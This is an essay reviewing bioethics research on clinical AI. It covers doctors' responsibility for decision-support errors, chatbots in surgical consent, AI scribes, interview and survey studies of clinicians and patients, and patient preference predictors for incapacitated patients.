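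Wenke Liedtke and Martin Langanke, who have both written with Salloch on decision support, treat responsibility as a relation in *Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS* (2026): someone is responsible to someone, for something, to a certain extent, over a certain period and under certain norms. In these terms, Salloch's statement in the interview is about who can be responsible, which she limits to humans. Smith and colleagues agree, although they count companies as well as individuals. They dispute the extent of the doctor's responsibility after something has gone wrong.

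Smith and colleagues do not contradict the Zentrale Ethikkommission's 2021 statement either, since the commission also opposed putting the whole burden on doctors. They differ from it mainly on what a doctor can check. They doubt that the plausibility check the commission asked for can reliably catch an opaque system's errors, and for some errors they are surely right. Co-reasoning would expose a misleading prescription record, because the patient knows about it, but if the software misreads a shadow on a scan, neither the patient nor the doctor may be able to tell.

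Salloch and Eriksen's distinction between answering and being accountable would be useful for doctors too. A doctor could owe the patient an explanation for relying on a system without bearing all the consequences of its hidden faults. Robert Ranisch, who warned of a "scapegoat-in-the-loop" in a commentary on their article, has since worked on conditions for holding doctors responsible. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, he and Wiliński require that doctors have the knowledge they need to do their duty and that strict standards define the duty and its limits. Few doctors who use an opaque system could meet the first condition for every recommendation.

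### Language models in consent talks and medical notes

Salloch and her colleagues have since turned to AI systems that generate language. *Large language models for surgical informed consent* (2025), by Rudra, Salloch and others, is about chatbots that help to inform patients before an operation. Such a program can answer repeated questions at any hour. It can also write "I understand how frightening this must be", although it doesn't understand in the sense the patient is likely to assume.

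Rudra and colleagues called this active empathy and argued against it because it can create an illusion of emotional connection. They accepted a passive form, in which the program recognizes signs of fear or uncertainty and alerts the surgical team. If a patient asks for the third time whether people wake up during anaesthesia, the program would answer and alert the surgeon that the patient seems worried, so that the surgeon can respond in person. This position fits Holm and Ploug's objection better than it fits the remark they criticized, because if trust were all that mattered, a chatbot that faked sympathy convincingly would be a success.

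The proposal depends on a surgeon having time to respond. If nobody comes, the patient may be worse off with a program that only reports the fear than with one that offers some comfort.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. The Ethics and Theory of Digitalization in Healthcare Working Group's *Recent Publications* lists three articles on scribes from 2026 that Salloch wrote or co-wrote. She wrote *Doing Justice to the Patient's Words* alone and the other two, *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* and an article in *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, with Frank Ursin. Calling a scribe an epistemic agent means that it helps to produce knowledge rather than only storing it.

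A patient might say, "I stopped the tablets because I couldn't follow what my grandchildren were saying." An AI scribe could turn this into "non-adherent, reports side effects". The note is not exactly false, but it omits the patient's good reason for stopping, so the next doctor will read about an unreliable patient. On Salloch and Eriksen's account, the patient has lost standing as a knower, and a doctor who signs the draft after a quick look may not notice. One remedy in the spirit of co-reasoning would be to let patients read and correct the draft.

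Scribes appeal to hospitals mainly as a way to save time, but so far the savings look modest. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in California to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. The physicians occasionally found clinically significant errors.

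Doctors may still feel less burdened. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-Agent könnte Dokumentationsbelastung und Burnout von Klinikärzten reduzieren* (2026) reported similar results for a related tool at Stanford, which drafts summaries for discharge letters. Its use was associated with less burnout among doctors, although it saved them little time. The less carefully doctors check the drafts, the more time they will save.

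## What interviews, surveys and reviews found about clinical AI

From 2020 to 2023, Salloch's institute took part in DESIREE, the federally funded project on decision support in routine and emergency care. Heyen and Salloch had used a theory to work out how such software might change a doctor's work. DESIREE researchers put similar questions to people who might use the software or depend on it as patients. Hannover Medical School's *Research projects* describes DESIREE as a joint project, and researchers from Tübingen, Greifswald, Aachen, Bochum and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe co-wrote its largest interview paper.

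The team built its interviews around three systems:

- an app that uses AI to estimate how chronic kidney disease will progress and to help specialists plan treatment,
- a navigation system that uses AI to suggest to surgeons where to cut during an abdominal operation, and
- the Safety Box, a rule-based alarm that advises nurses and relatives caring for a ventilated patient at home.

Between April 2021 and April 2022, the researchers interviewed 15 medical students and 12 trainee nurses, all near the end of their training, and held three focus groups with 18 patients. The medical students discussed the kidney app and the surgical system, the trainee nurses discussed the Safety Box, and each patient group discussed the system closest to its own condition. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of the systems and said what they hoped and feared, so their answers reflect expectations rather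 than experience. The discussions took place before ChatGPT was released and concerned software built for a single task.

### What students, nurses and patients expected

Funer, Liedtke and colleagues published the first results, from the 27 interviews with students and trainee nurses, in *Responsibility and decision-making authority in using clinical decision support systems* in May 2023. The interviewees attached great importance to their own responsibility when software supports a decision. But one medical student feared being unable to tell whether an algorithm contained an error or had worked from faulty data, and ending up "helplessly in the hands of the developers". A doctor in that position has responsibility without the means to exercise it, a situation Smith and colleagues objected to in their argument about blame.

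In August 2024, Funer, Schneider and colleagues published the patients' views in *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which examined how all three groups expected communication and shared decision-making to change. Medical students mostly expected to talk more, because they would have to explain the system's results and what a probability means. Trainee nurses were more worried that colleagues would look at the screen instead of the patient. This difference may reflect the examples as much as the professions, since the students had been thinking about a prognosis and the nurses about an alarm.

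Patients on ventilators at home feared that a device's readings would override their wishes. One imagined a device showing that a patient was getting too much air, when the patient knew this and wanted the extra air to make speaking easier. The nurse would then have to decide whether to follow the patient or the device. The patient defended this choice as a right to "medical irrationality", but it isn't irrational, because only the patient can judge how much being able to speak is worth.

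The kidney patients thought more about disagreements between the doctor and the app. Some regarded the app as a second opinion, and one expected an awkward relationship with their doctor if they kept following the app over the doctor's advice. Another feared that health insurers would use the data to check whether patients took a drug as instructed, and pay for it only if they did. Most wanted to know when a recommendation came from software. One participant changed their mind during the evening, after considering that doctors also rely on new studies without mentioning each one.

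Some medical students suggested handling such disagreements by giving the patient both recommendations and letting the patient choose which to trust. Funer and colleagues thought this put too much responsibility on patients, who generally know less about how the system arrives at a recommendation and what it means clinically. They are right if the doctor does nothing more, but a doctor who also explains why the two recommendations differ, and which one seems better for this patient, is doing something closer to the co-reasoning that Salloch and Eriksen proposed.

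Students and patients agreed that doctors should obtain informed consent before using such systems but disagreed on how much doctors should explain. One patient recalled having to sign a form before even seeing a doctor. Another wanted to be able to ask the doctor to switch off the display of their vascular risk.

Funer and colleagues concluded that a system's effect on the relationship between clinicians and patients seems to depend less on what the system does than on how clinicians bring it into that relationship. This is plausible, but interviews about imagined use can't establish it. Establishing it would require comparing clinics that use the same system in different ways. The patients interviewed were also probably more engaged than most, because the team recruited them through self-help groups.

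### A survey of kidney specialists

Salloch and Tanja Bratan, a DESIREE researcher at the Fraunhofer institute, also worked on a survey connected with the kidney app. Kotsis, Bächle and colleagues (2023) questioned 54 nephrologists by telephone or online between August 2021 and March 2022 for *Expectation of clinical decision support systems*. Of the 48 who said how often they used decision support, 39 (81.2%) did so rarely or never. The most common reason was not knowing enough about the systems.

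They were nevertheless optimistic. Thirty-eight of 47 respondents (80.9%) said a system with personalized information and a prognosis would be helpful, and 34 of 46 (73.9%) were willing to try one. Almost all rated a prediction of how the disease would progress as important. But 17 of 45 largely or fully agreed that a good system should not change how their working day was organized, which could be a problem for software that needs someone to enter data.

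Respondents were more divided on the ethical questions. About two-thirds did not expect doctors to lose clinical skills, and about 44% saw a lack of transparency as at least partly a problem. These figures are approximate because the paper's counts and percentages for this part do not match. It reports 24 respondents as 80.0% on one question and 68.9% on another.

Germany had 1,125 nephrologists in outpatient practice in 2021, so the survey reached about one in twenty. The researchers recruited through existing collaborators, a conference talk and articles in two specialist magazines, which probably attracted doctors who already liked the idea. The survey is good evidence that some specialists would test such an app, but not that they would still be using it a year later, since most had hardly used anything like it.

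### How much a doctor needs to understand

In *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding*, published in October 2024, Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues used the interviews with the 15 medical students to examine how well the students thought a doctor must understand a system, and why. The survey had only touched on this question. All the students wanted scientific proof that the system benefits patients. The researchers also found two patterns of argument, which they called "the one relying" and "the one controlling".

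A doctor who relies on the system accepts that medicine always involves mistakes and chooses whatever causes the fewest. On this view, the doctor need not know how the system works if studies show that doctors do better with it and the proper authorities have approved it. Harm that results from following it is not the doctor's fault, provided the patient knew about the risks. One student thought it would be wrong to distrust an AI system merely because it sometimes made different mistakes from a human.

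A doctor who controls the system also wants fewer mistakes, but feels personally obliged to catch them for each patient. This doctor wants to know what data the developers used, roughly how machine learning works and how the software reached a particular recommendation. Another student said a doctor who blindly trusted the machine would be committing malpractice.

The controlling attitude doesn't always help patients, even though it is the more attractive one. Suppose a system gives the right recommendation in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in 12. If four of the overrides correct mistakes and eight replace right answers with wrong ones, only 86 patients get the right recommendation. Funer and colleagues recognized that checking each case could lead to more errors overall. But a system that does well on average may do badly for patients unlike those in its training data, and a doctor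 who relies on it without asking about the data is unlikely to notice.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is, and some students combined the two. Funer and colleagues saw an advantage in interviewing students because everyday constraints had not yet weakened their ideals. But students also don't yet know how much checking they will manage at the end of a night shift.

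For *KI in der bildgebenden Diagnostik verantwortet vertrauen*, Brandt, Fritz and colleagues (2025) interviewed six radiologists and four pathologists, two of them veterinary, between December 2023 and February 2024. All ten had worked with AI tools, and eight had done research on them. Like the students who wanted to control the system, the interviewees considered themselves fully responsible within their own area of work. They rejected blind trust, and one compared AI to a student assistant. Several thought manufacturers should be liable for faulty software, much as they are for a catheter that breaks inside a patient.

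Yet the radiologist who made the comparison with a student assistant no longer rechecks the software's bone measurements. Doctors cared little about explanations for narrow, well-defined tasks, but much more for complex diagnoses. This suggests that relying on the software and controlling it are more ways of working than types of doctor, and that one doctor may switch between them several times a day. Students who had never used such a system could hardly have reported this.

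Brandt and colleagues took a position between the two attitudes. They concluded that a doctor might meet the knowledge requirement for responsibility without checking every result, by testing a system thoroughly on a particular task and continuing to re-evaluate it. Doctors already delegate work to colleagues on similar terms. This approach would be sensible for bone measurements but is riskier where errors are rare and serious, because a doctor may need to see a great many cases before encountering an error.

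The interviews also showed an unresolved conflict between checking the AI system's results and saving time. The radiologists wanted to be able to check the results, but one of them described days with 200 chest X-rays, 180 of them normal, and hoped the software would remove at least 150 to leave time for the rest. Doctors could not catch what the software missed in images they never opened. The respondent suggested making the software overcautious, which would make misses less likely but still leave the removed images unchecked.

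Experienced users give better evidence than students, but they too were describing their own behaviour. Direct observation, as in Salloch's cancer study in Bochum, would better show how often doctors really check.

DESIREE published its recommendations in 2024 in the *Bundesgesundheitsblatt*, a German public health journal, with Bratan as first author and Salloch as a co-author. According to the title listed by the Ethics and Theory of Digitalization in Healthcare Working Group, they concern the responsible design and use of AI that supports doctors and nurses. The interview studies also point to several practical steps. Hospitals could train staff in statistics and the basics of machine learning, write consent forms in plain language, and have clinicians ask each patient beforehand what they want to know. These steps take time, which could offset some of the time many people hope AI will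 save.

### Decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves

When an intensive care patient is unconscious and has left no usable advance directive, relatives or other surrogates usually have to work out what the patient would have chosen. They are often wrong, and many find the task distressing. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from data on what similar people prefer.

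Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, with Salloch as senior author, collected the arguments about this and similar tools in a systematic review of reasons, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (2023). They searched four databases in September 2022, analysed 44 papers and sorted the reasons mainly by the principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Reasons for using AI | Reasons against |
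|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | More accurate predictions would get more patients the treatment they want | Predictions from social and demographic data reduce a person to statistics |
| Beneficence | Surrogates and clinicians would have better information, even where no ethics service exists | A good algorithm can be wrong about an individual, and it lacks empathy and a grasp of context |
| Avoiding harm | Surrogates would carry less of the burden | Surrogates may feel worse if the program contradicts them, and clinicians may lose ethical skills |
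| Justice | Decisions might become less biased | Training data contain existing biases, and hospitals could favour predictions that suit their budgets |

Arguments about autonomy were by far the most common. Few papers discussed justice, and most did not mention the difficulty of understanding how a program reaches its result. Benzinger and colleagues called for more work on both subjects.

A review like this shows which arguments are in circulation, but not how good they are. Benzinger and colleagues did not grade the papers, because ethicists have no agreed standard for doing so. The frequencies also do not measure how widely people hold a view. Of the 44 papers, 20 were commentaries and 16 came from a single journal, so a few much-discussed articles had a large influence on the totals. The debate was also mostly about software that did not exist, since researchers had built only one of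 the five tools discussed. That tool, METHAD, rates a proposed treatment between 0 and 1, and researchers had tried it only on hypothetical cases.

For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 200 German anesthesiologists and 200 internists about a preference predictor. They chose these specialties because doctors in them often treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. They recruited from an online panel of doctors until each group was full, so the survey has no response rate. The doctors were sceptical but did not reject the idea outright. They had a more favourable view of clinical ethics services, in which trained people help staff and families with hard cases. Of the doctors surveyed, 81.8% had access to such a service, and 59.3% of those with access had used it.

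In their own words, 122 doctors (30.5%) hoped for faster decisions and 88 (22%) for more objective ones. The most common fear, named by 146 (36.5%), was that decisions would become less human. Another 55 mentioned relying too much on the program, and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. Three saw no risks, and 21 saw no benefits.

More than 70% of respondents fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace how the program reached its result, which most papers in the review had not addressed. One respondent wrote that irrational decisions can be legitimate too, much as the patient on a ventilator had argued. Another feared discrimination against disabled people, because healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability, while many disabled people report a good quality of life and would want every available treatment. A predictor trained mainly on healthy people's answers could misjudge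 the wishes of thousands of patients in the same way.

The doctors were judging a program that works from data in the medical record. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Salloch and eleven co-authors, including Rid, Wendler and the first author, Brian Earp, proposed a predictor tailored to the individual patient. A substituted judgement is a decision in which someone else tries to choose as the patient would have. The personalized predictor, or P4, would be a language model trained on a person's own texts. If that person later lost the capacity to decide, the model would estimate which of the available treatments they would want.

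If a 78-year-old retired teacher could no longer communicate after a severe stroke, a predictor based on population data would use her age, her diagnosis and what people like her tend to choose. A P4 might also draw on an old email, written after she visited a friend in a nursing home, in which she said she could bear not walking but not being unable to talk. This partly answers the complaint about reducing people to statistics, but it creates a new difficulty, because she may have written that email on a bad day and never thought about it again.

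The main objection concerns autonomy and would apply even if the prediction were perfect. Benzinger and colleagues distinguish autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty requires patients to weigh the options and decide for themselves, which a program that predicts the teacher's choice does not enable her to do. Authenticity requires that the treatment fit her values, so a better prediction serves her autonomy in this sense. They add that the sovereignty view counts equally against decisions by relatives. The objection is therefore a good reason not to describe the P4's output as the teacher's decision, but not a reason to prefer her son's guess.

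Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues returned to the debate in 2025 with *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, which, according to its subtitle, clarifies the P4's role in substituted judgement. The title suggests they would reply that others can still respect the values the teacher held when she could decide for herself, much as courts respect a will. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks her earlier values no longer matter. But people write wills for others to act on, and she did not write her emails for that purpose, so it matters whether she agreed to this use of them while she still could.

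Their 2026 reply is titled *"Let's Build It and Find Out!"* and discusses next steps, which suggests that they think experiments could answer some of the remaining questions. Researchers could, for example, recruit volunteers who can still speak for themselves and train a model on each volunteer's texts. They could then ask the volunteer, the volunteer's partner and the model the same questions about treatment, and see whether the partner or the model came closer to the volunteer's answers, though healthy volunteers may want something different once they are ill. Even if the model clearly came closer, that would probably not satisfy the 146 doctors who feared that decisions would become less human, since far fewer had mentioned wrong predictions.
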